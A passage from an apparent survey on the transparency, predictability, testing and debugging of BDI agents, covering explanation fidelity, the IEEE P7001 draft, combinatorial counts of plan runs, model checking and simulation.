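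Other researchers have used "transparency" to mean that a system reports how reliable it is. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who received extra feedback about an imperfect system's failures learned when to rely on it. Such feedback helps someone decide whether to trust an output, but it is less useful to a developer, who needs to know which plan failed and why.

Transparency can also mean that a robot alerts people to its own unexpected behaviour. For a 2006 study, Kim and Hinds built a robot that did this only when it judged its behaviour abnormal. Theodorou and colleagues worry that this replaces one black box with another, since a robot may not recognise its own misbehaviour. They add that recognising trouble is often easier than diagnosing it. For example, a robot with a model of its surroundings can detect that its sensor readings are improbable without being able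 to identify the cause.

Plan failure gives developers a built-in warning of faults in a BDI agent, but it misses an important class of them. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic agent that successfully sets every signal at a junction to green, which triggers no warning because no plan has failed.

Theodorou and colleagues prefer to define transparency as exposing a robot's decision making at all times, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They think people should be able to ask for an accurate account of the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability, and of any unexpected events. For developers, they have in mind something like an ordinary debugger that shows which action the agent is selecting, why, and how it moves from one action to the next.

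This definition is closest to what BDI agents are supposed to offer, but it does not distinguish between several things a developer may want. A partial model can be adequate for one of them and useless for another.

### Inspecting, explaining, predicting and proving

At minimum, a developer may want to inspect the agent's current state, but even this can fail if the agent doesn't keep the information. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found an example in CAN, a formal language for BDI agents. One rule in CAN removed any intention that could take no further step, whether it had finished or failed, so nobody could tell afterwards which had happened. They changed the language so that each external event has an identifier and a status: pending, active, success or failure.

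They also added an estimate of progress, calculated as the agent's position in its current plan divided by the length of that plan. In their example, an agent is three steps into a four-step plan when an action fails. It switches to a five-step plan, two steps of which it has already completed, so its progress drops from 75% to 40%. Both figures are accurate, but a person who sees only the percentages will wonder how the agent undid its work.

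To explain a past action, a developer needs to know what actually caused it. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, use *veracity* to mean whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasoning. They have most confidence in explanations that come directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what it did and considered. If the explanations come from a separate model of the system, someone has to check that the model matches the system.

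Winikoff and colleagues scored six systems on several questions, including whether their explanations reflect their actual reasons. A simulation of search-and-rescue drones, built with BDI goals and plans, generated its explanations automatically from logs, so the researchers rated these explanations as reliable. ChatGPT, which they asked for travel recommendations, offered many kinds of explanation, but they found no information on any measures to make these reflect its actual reasons.

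*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes routing all of a robot's information through a central component so that it can be logged. A BDI agent in that component makes the high-level decisions, while neural networks have narrower jobs, such as classifying images. A developer could then find out that the robot turned left because it believed there was a person ahead, but the agent's beliefs would not explain why the image classifier reported a person.

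*Predicting* the next action is harder than explaining the last one, because the developer can't consult a log of what hasn't happened yet. *Proving* that some behaviour never occurs sounds harder still, since the proof has to cover every state the agent could reach. But it can sometimes succeed where prediction fails. Take the agent from the previous section that can go home by train, bicycle or bus. Its bicycle plan requires that it not be raining, so a developer can prove that the agent never starts that plan while it believes it is raining. The proof doesn't depend on which of the other plans the agent would choose. (It also doesn't show that the agent never cycles in the rain. The belief could be false, or the rain could start on the way.)

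### When a description is enough to predict

We can state exactly what a partial model must contain to support prediction. A *full state* is everything in the program's memory that can affect its behaviour, including the interpreter's variables. In each cycle, the program starts in a full state *s* and receives an input *e*. It then performs the action act(*s*, *e*) and moves to the state next(*s*, *e*). A description *d* maps each full state to the beliefs, goals and intentions it contains.

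The description suffices for prediction if, for any two full states *s* and *t* with *d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*), and for any input *e*:

- act(*s*, *e*) = act(*t*, *e*)
- *d*(next(*s*, *e*)) = *d*(next(*t*, *e*))

The upper line means that two states with the same description lead to the same action. The lower line means that their successors share a description too, so the same reasoning applies to the next cycle and the one after that. Together they allow someone who knows the description, the program's rules and the coming inputs to predict a run of any length. Without the lower line, the developer could predict one action and then lose track. (In automata theory, a relation between states with these properties is a kind of *bisimulation*.)

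The agent that goes home does not meet this condition. In Winikoff and Cranefield's pseudocode, the interpreter uses a variable called `tried-plans` to record the plans it has already tried for a goal. This variable is not a belief, a goal or an intention.

Suppose that the interpreter always selects the first applicable plan in the library, which lists the train plan before the bus plan. Two copies of the agent, Early and Late, are standing at the station in the rain. Both correctly believe that a train is about to arrive, both have the goal of going home, and neither has a plan under way. Early has just received the goal. Late received it at the office and walked to the station, but its train plan failed because an earlier train was too full to board.

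| | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Train imminent, raining, at the station | Train imminent, raining, at the station |
| Goal | Go home | Go home |
| Plans under way | None | None |
| `tried-plans` | Empty | Train |
| What it does next | Takes the train | Walks to the bus stop |

Late wants to go home and believes a train is coming, yet it walks away from the station. A developer cannot explain this by examining Late's beliefs and goals, however carefully.

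Adding `tried-plans` to the description fixes this case. In general, whenever two states share a description but lead to different actions or different descriptions, the developer can add whatever distinguishes them. For a program with finitely many states this process must end, at worst when the description has become the full state, and then the developer gains nothing from the mental vocabulary. The vocabulary's usefulness therefore depends on how much the developer has to add before the description becomes as unwieldy as the program. A realistic agent needs a set of tried plans for every goal it is still pursuing, including subgoals, and its queue of unprocessed events.

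To predict an agent's behavior, the developer needs to know the program's rules as well as a sufficient description of the agent's state. These include any rules that stay fixed while the program runs, such as Rosie's override conditions. If the interpreter chooses among plans at random, as PRS does by default, the developer can at most expect states with the same description to give the same probabilities for the agent's behavior.

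The condition is the same whether the mental states are built in or merely ascribed. The three beliefs that McCarthy ascribed to his thermostat are enough to predict every signal it sends to the heating, given the coming temperatures, but not whether the heating is on, because when the room is OK that depends on which signal came last. So a thermostat with ascribed beliefs can meet the condition where a purpose-built BDI agent fails it, and the result depends on what the observer wants to predict.

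A tester who can't read the interpreter's variables can still look for such failures. Winikoff and colleagues suggest finding two scenarios in which the system behaves differently, even though its explanation in one cites only features present in both. For example, Late might explain that it took the bus because it wanted to go home and the bus plan is always available. Both reasons also apply to Early, which took the train, so the explanation must have left something out.

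### Is a good enough model good enough?

Few large agents will meet the condition with a description short enough to use, and some researchers don't think they need to. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, argue that a person's model of another agent need not be entirely accurate, so long as it predicts well enough to guide the person's own actions. Ideally, the model would include an accurate estimate of how inaccurate it is.

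On this view, how good a model is depends on the decision it is used for. Confusing Early with Late may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the agent will be home by evening, but it does matter to someone who has to buy the agent's ticket in advance and needs to know whether it will take the train or the bus. A partial model is good enough for a decision if the same choice is right in all the states it fails to distinguish.

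The estimate of error is useful because developers can often measure it. Suppose the agent's logs contain 50 moments when it wanted to go home, had no plan under way and believed a train was imminent, and it took the train in 48 of them. A developer who predicts "train" in this situation should expect to be wrong about 4% of the time. But that figure comes from ordinary days. When trains are overcrowded, more agents will be in Late's position and the error rate will rise, probably at the same times that people want to know what the agents are doing.

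Wortham and colleagues write about people who encounter a robot unexpectedly, and they treat verifying the robot's behaviour as a separate matter from understanding it. Developers often have to do both. A model that is right 96% of the time is an excellent guide to where to look first for a bug, but it isn't enough to guarantee that a drone will never take off with a faulty engine.

People's confidence that they understand an agent is not a safe substitute for a measured error rate. *Using Other Minds* (Wortham, 2018) reports experiments in which a talking robot made observers much more confident that they understood it, but accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the experiments.

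### Misleading names

A developer's partial model can also include abilities the program lacks, because developers read the names in a program as well as its code and may credit it with abilities that only the names suggest. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". The programmer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine summarises the point by saying that researchers name parts of a program after what they would like it to do rather than what it does. McDermott, an AI researcher, admitted to making the same mistakes.

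The glossary entry Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as typical examples, so BDI programs are an obvious target. McDermott's remedy was to replace the suggestive name with a meaningless one, such as G0034, and see whether anyone could still be convinced that the program did what the old name implied. Here are two of the heating agent's plans after that treatment:

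```
+!g17(c1)  : p9(c2)   <-  !g21(c3); a4(c5)
+!g21(c3)  : p12(c6)  <-  a8(c7)
```

If the same substitutions are made everywhere, and `a4` and `a8` still operate the boiler and the window motor, the agent behaves exactly as before. A developer can still work out that the agent pursues `g21` for the sake of `g17`, and that it can't pursue `g21` without the entry `p12(c6)`. So the structure that makes "it is doing this in order to do that" true does not depend on the names. But the two lines don't show that `p12(c6)` has anything to do with a working motor, or that it should be called a belief.

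One reply to McDermott is to define the mental terms by how the program's states relate to the world. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling did this for knowledge in 1986. On their definition, a machine in a certain internal state knows that the window is open if the window is open in every situation in which the machine could be in that state. The definition applies whatever the programmer called the state, and even if the machine stores no sentences. But it is so strict that if the window sensor can stick, the heating agent never *knows* that the window is open. It also does not cover false beliefs, which are often what a developer is looking for.

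Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, point out that Rosenschein and Kaelbling gave no account of desire or intention. Their own criteria cover all three states and refer only to what an observer can see going into and coming out of the agent:

- An agent *believes* something if it has received information that it is true and has not since received information that it is false.
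- An agent *intends* an action if, whenever it also believes that the opportunity has come, it goes on to perform the action. It must also never perform the action without having first been in that condition.
- An agent's *desire* leads to an intention in the same way, given a belief in some additional reason.

Jonker and colleagues illustrate intention with an animal that can sometimes see food and sometimes finds a screen in its way. An observer records four runs of six moments each. In three runs, the animal eventually eats. In the other, food is in view from the third moment and the screen is gone from the fourth, yet the animal doesn't eat. They find a statement about the past that fits all four runs: the animal intends to eat when it sees food and has previously seen food disappear. In the run where it doesn't eat, it has never seen food disappear.

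The same criteria can test a label inside a program. The entry `motor(working)` qualifies as a belief if the agent has it when, and only when, its latest information is that the motor works. If the developer wrote the entry into the initial store and no sensor ever updates it, it doesn't qualify, and it would mislead anyone who took it for information about the motor.

The criteria also have weaknesses. Four runs don't determine a unique statement. In this example, "the animal found food in its first two looks" fits just as well, and only more observations could separate the two. The criterion for intention sets no deadline for the action, so developers can use it to predict that the agent will act, but not when. It is also too strict for agents that change their minds. If an open-minded agent drops an intention after the opportunity arises but before acting on it, the criterion implies that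 the agent never had the intention. Jonker and colleagues leave the revision of intentions to later work. They also assume that two copies of an agent with the same input history will be in the same internal state, which random plan selection violates.

Still, both replies turn the choice of a name into a claim that someone can check. McDermott's warning then applies to whatever the check does not cover. For example, an entry may pass the test for belief even if the agent draws none of the conclusions that people would expect from someone who held that belief. A developer can rely on the predictions that the definition supports, but needs separate evidence for any others.

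### How much detail to show

Showing everything doesn't work, even if leaving things out causes wrong predictions. Theodorou and colleagues explain that the planners they use for robots may call parts of a plan thousands of times a minute, far faster than anyone can follow, and that a user who receives all of this information will find the system unusable.

They recommend choosing a *level of abstraction*, meaning how much detail a description keeps, to suit the user, the type of system and its purpose. A developer needs raw sensor readings to calibrate the sensors, but research they cite found that people without technical training neither understood nor remembered such readings. A completion bar might serve these people better. A display for a group of robots could treat them as one entity and show averages.

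People who build agents today make a similar distinction. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built systems of several cooperating language models. One participant wanted developers to be able to see a system's inner workings. Another said that developers need detail to isolate bugs, while end users do better with summaries that build trust.

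However, a summary groups together states in which agents may behave differently. Ten robots with half-full batteries have the same average charge as five with full batteries and five with empty ones, but only in the first group can every robot set out on a job. Before displaying an average, a developer has to ask what someone will use it to predict.

An alternative is to let the question determine the detail. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses an agent that can get coffee from the kitchen, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. Asked why it did so, it gives six factors:

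- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the agent gives only two reasons: it had its own card and preferred to use it. The method omits reasons the two options share, such as those for going to the kitchen at all.

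Winikoff tested such explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred the shorter ones. Giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse. This is a reason not to assume that more information means more transparency.

The shorter answer is risky for debugging. Winikoff assumes that a person who asks about an action accepts everything the agent did before it. Suppose, though, that Ann was in her office all along and the agent's belief about her was false. Only the six-factor answer includes that belief, so a developer who asks only about staff cards will never see it. Short answers are safest when the developer can still consult the full record.

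Keeping that record also has drawbacks. Theodorou and colleagues note that stored sensor data and internal states are a target for hackers and could be misused for profiling. They also think transparency can make a robot less useful when its usefulness depends on people trusting it, as with a companion robot for children. But a clear view of an agent's goals and actions can help its operators trace an attack while it is happening.

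### What the IEEE standard asks for

Since different people need different information, a standard for transparency has to specify whom the information is for. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes the engineering body IEEE's draft of such a standard, IEEE 7001. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction that are meaningful to the recipient. The draft defines *explainability* as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

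The draft names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The requirements for two of the groups, as they apply to robots, are roughly these:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
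| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels of transparency for investigators build on one another, but those for users need not, since a designer may give users an interactive simulation instead of a manual. Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designers tested and verified the system, and at higher levels they may need its source code.

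Winfield and colleagues count developers among the people who apply the standard, not among the five groups it is meant to benefit. Level 4 for accident investigators is probably the closest match to a BDI developer's needs, because it requires the reasons behind decisions. But the draft doesn't prescribe how to implement any level, and how well level 4 meets those needs depends largely on what the developer counts as a reason. For example, a log of Late's beliefs and goals would not show that it took the bus because it had already tried the train.

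A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so we learn little from compliance alone. Winfield and colleagues therefore want assessors to report the level for each group, and designers to assess the risks before choosing target levels. In one of their examples, a company designing a hospital cleaning robot decides that level 3 is enough for accident investigators, because the robot has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn.

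The standard's drafters disagreed about whether a plain log is enough. Turning a log into an explanation makes it easier to understand, but adds an interpretation generated by the system, which may be wrong. Winikoff and colleagues make a related criticism of one of the draft's worked examples, a medical diagnosis system that must answer clinicians' "why?" and "what if?" questions. The assessment doesn't cover how those answers are produced or how anyone could know that they give the real reasons. A made-up reason would not comply with the draft's definition, which requires honest information, but the assessment includes no check that would detect one.

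## Can a developer predict a BDI agent from its program?

A developer who wants to know what an agent will do next must rely mainly on its program, since a log shows only what the agent has already done. BDI programs have a clear advantage here because each plan states which event triggers it and when it applies, so a developer can read a single plan and know when the agent might use it.

### Adding a plan

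Suppose the agent that goes home by train, bicycle or bus should also be able to take a taxi. The developer adds one plan:

```
+!go_home : true  <-  call(taxi); ride(home)
```

Nothing else in the program has to change. Winikoff and Cranefield explain that the part of a BDI program that sets a goal contains no code for choosing among the plans, so there is no list of options to update. Rao and Georgeff count this among the main reasons for their systems' success.

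Rao and Georgeff report that the time needed to change an air-combat tactic fell from two months to less than a day, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The two, who are among the approach's leading developers, give the figure in a single sentence and don't say how the times were measured or how many changes they covered. They present it as an example of users encoding their own knowledge without having to master a low-level language. If tactics experts had previously waited for FORTRAN programmers, much of the saving may have come from ending that wait.

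A new plan can also change what the old ones achieve. Suppose the heating agent gets a plan that opens the window when the air is stale. If it pursues warmth and fresh air at once, it may shut the window to keep the room warm, open it again to let in fresh air, and then switch on the boiler while the window is open, even though each plan is sensible on its own. Logan points out in *An Agent Programming Manifesto* that the features common to BDI languages work well only when plans don't conflict, because the agent may interleave their steps in any order. A developer could add a test that checks the agent's other intentions before it adopts a plan. But the developer might then have to change that test for every new plan, and would lose the modularity that made plans easy to add.

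Some connections between plans don't appear in the program at all. Here is a cleaning robot with two plans (a plus sign without an exclamation mark means that the trigger is a new belief):

```
+!clean(floor)  : true  <-  sweep(hall); sweep(kitchen)
+battery(low)   : true  <-  go(charger); recharge
```

When the battery runs low, the robot forms an intention to recharge, but the intention has no goal attached. The developer presumably wanted the robot to keep its battery above some level so that it could finish cleaning. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, observe that this purpose exists only in the designer's mind. A developer who inherits the robot can't find it in the code or in the running intention.

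Bordini and colleagues propose that every plan should have an explicit goal, and that reactions such as recharging should sit inside the plan they serve. The robot would then react to a low battery as part of cleaning, and a different top-level goal could have a different reaction. They built this into two existing languages, Jason and ASTRA. This design makes the purpose of a reaction visible, but the interpreter has to do extra work in each cycle to check whether any goal has already been met.

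### Counting the ways home

Even when each plan is clear, the agent may combine its plans in a great many ways. Winikoff and Cranefield count these combinations by treating a run as a sequence of actions, each of which succeeds or fails. They consider two runs different if their sequences differ.

In the original program for going home, the train and bus plans have four actions each and the bicycle plan has one. A plan can succeed in only one way, with all its actions succeeding, but it can fail at any of them. The train and bus plans can therefore each fail in four ways and the bicycle plan in one. Suppose that all three plans are applicable throughout and that the agent may try them in any order.

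If the agent gives up after one failure, there are 3 successful runs and 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 failed ones. If it retries, the successful runs are:

- 3 in which the plan it tries first succeeds
- 18 in which one plan fails and the next succeeds (9 ways to fail, each with 2 plans left to choose from)
- 48 in which two plans fail and the last one succeeds

The 48 comes from the pairs of plans that can fail. Train and bicycle can fail in 4 × 1 ways, train and bus in 4 × 4, and bicycle and bus in 1 × 4, which makes 24, and each pair can fail in either order. This brings the total number of successful runs to 69. For the goal to fail, all three plans must fail, which can happen in 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 ways for each of the 6 possible orders, or 96 ways. Retrying therefore increases the number of possible runs from 12 to 165.

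Adding the two-action taxi plan raises the total to 1,357. The developer wrote one line and left the other plans unchanged, but the agent may now take a taxi wherever it would previously have used one of them.

A developer who knows the order in which the interpreter tries plans can rule out most of these runs. If the order is always train, bicycle, bus, only 25 of the 165 remain. A developer who also knew which actions would fail could predict the exact run. The plan library usually contains neither piece of information, because the order depends on the selection rule and the failures depend on the world.

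### Why retries matter so much

In larger programs, plans set subgoals, which have plans of their own. Winikoff and Cranefield represent this as a *goal-plan tree*. A goal is achieved when one of the plans under it succeeds, and a plan succeeds only if all the subgoals under it are achieved.

They derive general formulas for regular trees, in which every goal has the same number of plans, *j*. If each of these plans can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, then with retries:

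successes of the goal = *s* × [*j* + *j*(*j* − 1)*f* + *j*(*j* − 1)(*j* − 2)*f*² + … + *j*! *f*^(*j* − 1)]

failures of the goal = *j*! × *f*^*j*

Each successive term in the brackets adds one more failed plan before the plan that works. The number of ways a plan can succeed is the product of the numbers of ways its subgoals can succeed. The number of ways it can fail is the sum of the ways it can fail at each step after all earlier steps have succeeded.

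Here are the results for a tree with two plans per goal. Each plan at the bottom has one action. Each of the others has two subgoals, with one action before them, one between them and one after them.

| Levels of goals | Goals | Plans | Successes / failures without retries | Successes / failures with retries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 / 26 | 1,024 / 1,922 |
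| 3 | 21 | 42 | 128 / 614 | about 6.33 × 10¹² / 1.82 × 10¹³ |

The middle row shows that the growth comes from runs in which one plan fails and the agent tries another. The top goal has two plans, each of which can succeed in 16 ways and fail in 31. Either plan can be tried first, so there are 2 × 16 = 32 ways for the first plan to succeed. There are another 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways for the first plan to fail and the second to succeed, so almost all the successful runs include a failed plan.

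One level up, a plan must achieve two such goals in sequence. It can succeed in 1,024 × 1,024 ways, or about a million, and fail in about three million. If the agent can retry after a failure, these two numbers multiply, and the total reaches the trillions. Without retries, a failure ends the run, so the numbers don't multiply.

Many of these runs involve an implausible number of failures, so Winikoff and Cranefield tried limiting the share of actions that could fail. In a larger tree, with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, allowing at most one action in ten to fail cut the number of successful runs from about 10¹⁰⁷ to about 10⁴⁸, which is still far too many to test.

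The same retries make the agent's final result easier to predict. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated that if each action has a 5% chance of failing, the top goal of this larger tree has a 72% chance of failing without retries and a 0.81% chance with them. So a developer can be confident that the agent will achieve its goal while having little idea how. The calculation assumes that actions fail independently and that an applicable plan is always available. If there is a 5% chance of finding no applicable plan each time the agent looks for one, the chance of failure with retries rises to 12.8%. A power cut that disabled several plans at once would also make the agent less reliable than calculated.

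### Is this peculiar to BDI programs?

Any program with many choices has many possible runs, so Winikoff and Cranefield compared BDI programs with conventional ones of the same size. The 21-goal tree contains 62 actions. A conventional program with 62 statements and no loops can have at most 6,973,568,802 paths, which it reaches by making 20 three-way choices and one two-way choice in sequence. The BDI program has about 3,500 times as many. Typical conventional programs have far fewer paths than the maximum for their size. Those with seven statements have an average of 4.4 paths and a maximum of 12.

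This comparison matches programs by size, not by behavior. A conventional program that tried the same alternatives in every order would have just as many runs, but its developer would have to write the retrying explicitly. So the extra runs come from persistent retrying, which BDI languages make very easy to request, not from naming data structures after mental states.

Winikoff and Cranefield also checked their model against working software. They built two small trees in JACK, a commercial BDI platform, and made the platform run every combination of choices and failures. It produced 6 runs for one tree and 162 for the other, as the model predicted.

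They then applied the count to a business-process system at the carmaker Daimler, using a published diagram with 57 goals. Without retries, the system has 294,912 successful runs. With retries, it has about 10¹² if each plan at the bottom of the tree contains one action, and about 3 × 10²⁰ if each contains four. They did not run the system, so these are estimates of how many successful runs its structure allows.

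Daimler's developers found the system hard to test, even though they specified only ten scenarios. One of their main problems was finding context conditions that gave the right behaviour in all ten. They also warned that changing a variable used in many context conditions could affect a large part of the process. Each condition was easy to read on its own, but its effects depended on every plan that could change the variable.

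### How many tests are enough?

A developer cannot test every possible run of even the 21-goal program. Ten thousand tests would cover less than a billionth of its runs. Failed runs are especially hard to trigger because retries make failure rare. Developers could disable retries or keep the trees very shallow, but Winikoff and Cranefield note that the agent would then lose the flexibility that justified using a BDI language.

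Testers often settle for *branch coverage*, which requires the tests to follow each branch of the program at least once but not every combination of branches. Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, worked out how many tests this takes for the same trees. His figures count retries:

| Goals | Plans per goal | Successful runs | Tests for branch coverage | Tests for a conventional program of the same size |
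| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 2 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 78 | 62 |
| 259 | 2 | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 808 | 776 |
| 91 | 3 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2,961 | 363 |
| 157 | 3 | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 4,767 | 627 |

An automated test suite could handle these numbers. BDI programs still need more tests than conventional ones, and the gap is much wider when each goal has three plans.

Winikoff's method gives 37 tests for the agent that goes home, instead of 165, because different failures can lead to the same choice. If the train plan fails at any of its four steps, the agent next chooses between the bicycle and the bus. Testing every run means testing each of the four failures with every possible continuation. Branch coverage only requires each failure and each continuation to appear in some test.

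Which standard is fair depends on whether it matters how the agent reached a choice. Winikoff describes branch coverage as the accepted minimum for ordinary software and requiring a test of every path as overly conservative. But he also repeats an argument for the stricter standard, which is that an agent's earlier actions change the world in which its later plans have to work. For example, when the agent has tried only the train and then cycles home, branch coverage requires just one test, whichever step of the train plan failed, even though the bicycle is close at hand only if that plan failed before the agent set out.

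Branch coverage is therefore a reasonable standard when failed plans have no lasting effects, as when an agent looks up a price on one website after another. It is a poor standard for a robot that has moved, used fuel or picked something up before a plan failed. Even testing every path would miss some outcomes, because the same sequence of actions can have different results when the agent's beliefs contain different values.

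### Proving something about every run

Model checking systematically explores a model's states instead of running tests one at a time. Many runs pass through the same states, and the checking program can use abstractions to handle large groups of states together.

Early work on verifying BDI programs was complicated by the slightly different rules of each BDI language. In *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues designed an intermediate language into which developers could translate programs from several BDI languages, so that one checker could work for all of them. If the translation is wrong, however, the checker may prove a property of a program that behaves differently from the original. Dennis and colleagues recognised that they would also have to address the correctness of the translators.

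A checker called AJPF can now work on the code that the agent will actually run, if the developer writes it in the BDI language GWENDOLEN. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives an example of a property it can check, that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. For the agent that goes home, the equivalent would be:

```
eventually believes(home)
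```

The checker needs a model of the environment as well as the program. If any action can fail in this model, the property is false, and the checker can report a run that violates it, such as one in which the train is late, the bicycle has a puncture and the buses are on strike.

Now suppose the bus plan's actions always succeed in the model. The bus plan is always applicable, so an agent that hasn't got home by other means will eventually use it. Every run now ends at home, and the property holds whatever order the agent tries its plans in.

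The proof depends on the assumptions in the environment model, including that buses never go on strike and that every action ends. The second assumption is needed because an agent waiting for a bus that never arrives has not failed, so it will not try anything else. The model must also specify that the agent notices when it gets home. Like the earlier proof about cycling in the rain, this one covers only what the agent believes, which may be false.

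In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield judged that model checking was promising but limited to quite small agent systems. They also noted that one of the main earlier efforts had left out failure handling, which produces most of the runs. Checking small parts separately may help, since a proof about a subgoal covers all the situations in its model, while a test covers only those someone thought of, and a developer can combine the proof with proofs about other subgoals.

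### Running the agent in a simulated world

Simulation lets developers watch a whole system before they deploy it. But they have often had to write a simplified copy of the agents for the simulator, and the copy may behave well when the real program does not. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, connected a BDI framework to a simulator so that the same agent code could run in simulation and in deployment. The agents must get the time and any random numbers through a replaceable interface rather than directly from the computer, so that a developer can replay a faulty run exactly.

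Baiardi and colleagues simulated 17 drones, a leader and 16 followers. The leader flew in a circle of radius 5 metres and repeatedly invited nearby drones to join it. The followers had to space themselves evenly around the leader, 2.5 metres away. The drones' plans were only a few lines long, and the researchers deliberately made them depend on close timing.

They then ran the same code with three treatments of time. In the coarsest, all the drones completed a full cycle of sensing, deliberating and acting in each clock tick. In the middle version, each drone ran its cycle separately, but nothing could interrupt a cycle. In the finest, sensing, deliberating and acting were separate events, so a drone's information could go out of date before it acted.

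The drones kept their formation in the coarsest simulation, and also in the middle version when their timing was perfectly regular. In the finest version, drones that ran one cycle per second lost the formation, while drones that ran two could hold it. When the researchers made the timing less regular, errors appeared in the middle version as well. They then ran the code outside the simulator, with each drone as a separate thread on a desktop computer. The error didn't stabilize there either, which was consistent with the finest simulation.

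A developer could have read every plan in this program without finding the fault, because it came from how often the agents ran. A coarse simulation would have missed it too. The example was built to show this effect, and nobody flew the program on real drones, so we can't infer from it how common such faults are. But it shows that predicting how several agents will behave requires assumptions about timing that their plans don't contain.

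A simulation also doesn't show how much of the possible behaviour it has exercised. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses agents written in Jason to create difficult situations for a self-driving vehicle. It measures how many different scenarios and situations the tests produce, and how the agents act in them. The BDI agents do the testing here, but developers could apply similar measures when testing a BDI agent. Counting situations would complement counting branches, because the same branch may work well in one situation and badly in another.

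### Why few developers use these languages

Logan reviews surveys which suggest that BDI languages are not popular. We might expect them to be if modular plans made complex agents much easier to build. In the most recent survey, from 2014, Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer identified 46 mature applications of agent technology, and only 10% of these clearly used a BDI platform. The true share may be higher, since they could not find out which platform some applications used. In an earlier survey, with just 25 responses, at most 24% of projects used a BDI language.

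Others in the field have blamed poor tools, or the lack of ways to assure that agents behave correctly. Logan accepts that assurance is a valid concern but thinks the main problem is that BDI languages don't make programs much easier to write. C++ spread despite having worse early tools than C because it made certain kinds of program easier to write. BDI languages, in Logan's view, make it easy to choose a ready-made plan to suit the circumstances and try another if it fails, but a competent programmer can do that in a mainstream language with little extra work. Using a BDI language may therefore save less time than it takes to learn the new style of programming.

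The developer must still make the harder decisions, such as which of several applicable plans to use, which intention to pursue next, how to stop intentions from interfering with one another and when to abandon a goal. Logan argues that BDI languages will attract more users only if they handle such decisions. He makes an exception for a few niches where the benefits already outweigh the drawbacks, such as military simulation, the field of Rao and Georgeff's air-combat case.

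The surveys show that few projects used BDI languages, but not why, so Logan's explanation is still an inference from what the languages can do. The decisions he lists do make an agent harder to predict, because a developer can't read them off the plans. Moving these decisions into the language would help if developers could write them as rules in the same form as plans, as he recommends. It would help less if the platform made them by a complicated method of its own. One approach he cites schedules intentions with a procedure that involves chance. It can prevent an agent from opening the window it has just shut, but a developer reading the plans still couldn't tell which step would come next.

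## Do explanations in terms of beliefs and goals help developers find faults?

Debugging usually starts after an agent has done something wrong. The developer then has to find the *fault*, the part of the program that needs to change, which may be far from where the problem appeared. In *Simplifying the Development of Intelligent Agents*, Winikoff, Padgham and Harland (2001) listed the lack of good debugging tools among the reasons developers and final-year students struggled to build BDI agents.

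Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed a way to build such tools. To locate a fault, a developer first has to explain the unexpected behaviour. If an agent chooses its actions from its beliefs and goals, a record of those beliefs and goals as it runs provides much of what the explanation needs.

### Getting an answer from the record

Hindriks sketched his questions and answers informally, for agents whose rules pair a condition with a response. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, gave exact definitions for plans with several steps and built a prototype for a language like AgentSpeak. The prototype records each step the agent takes, whether the step succeeded, and what the agent believed before and after it. When a goal arises, the prototype also records which plans were applicable.

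To answer "why did you do that?", it finds the plan that contains the step and reports:

- the goal that triggered the plan
- the beliefs that satisfied the plan's context condition
- why the agent wasn't using any of the plans listed above this one for the same goal, each of which was either inapplicable or had already failed
- why the earlier steps in the plan succeeded

The third item would explain why Late walked away from the station even though a train was coming. The train plan had already failed, the bicycle plan did not apply because of the rain, and the bus plan came next.

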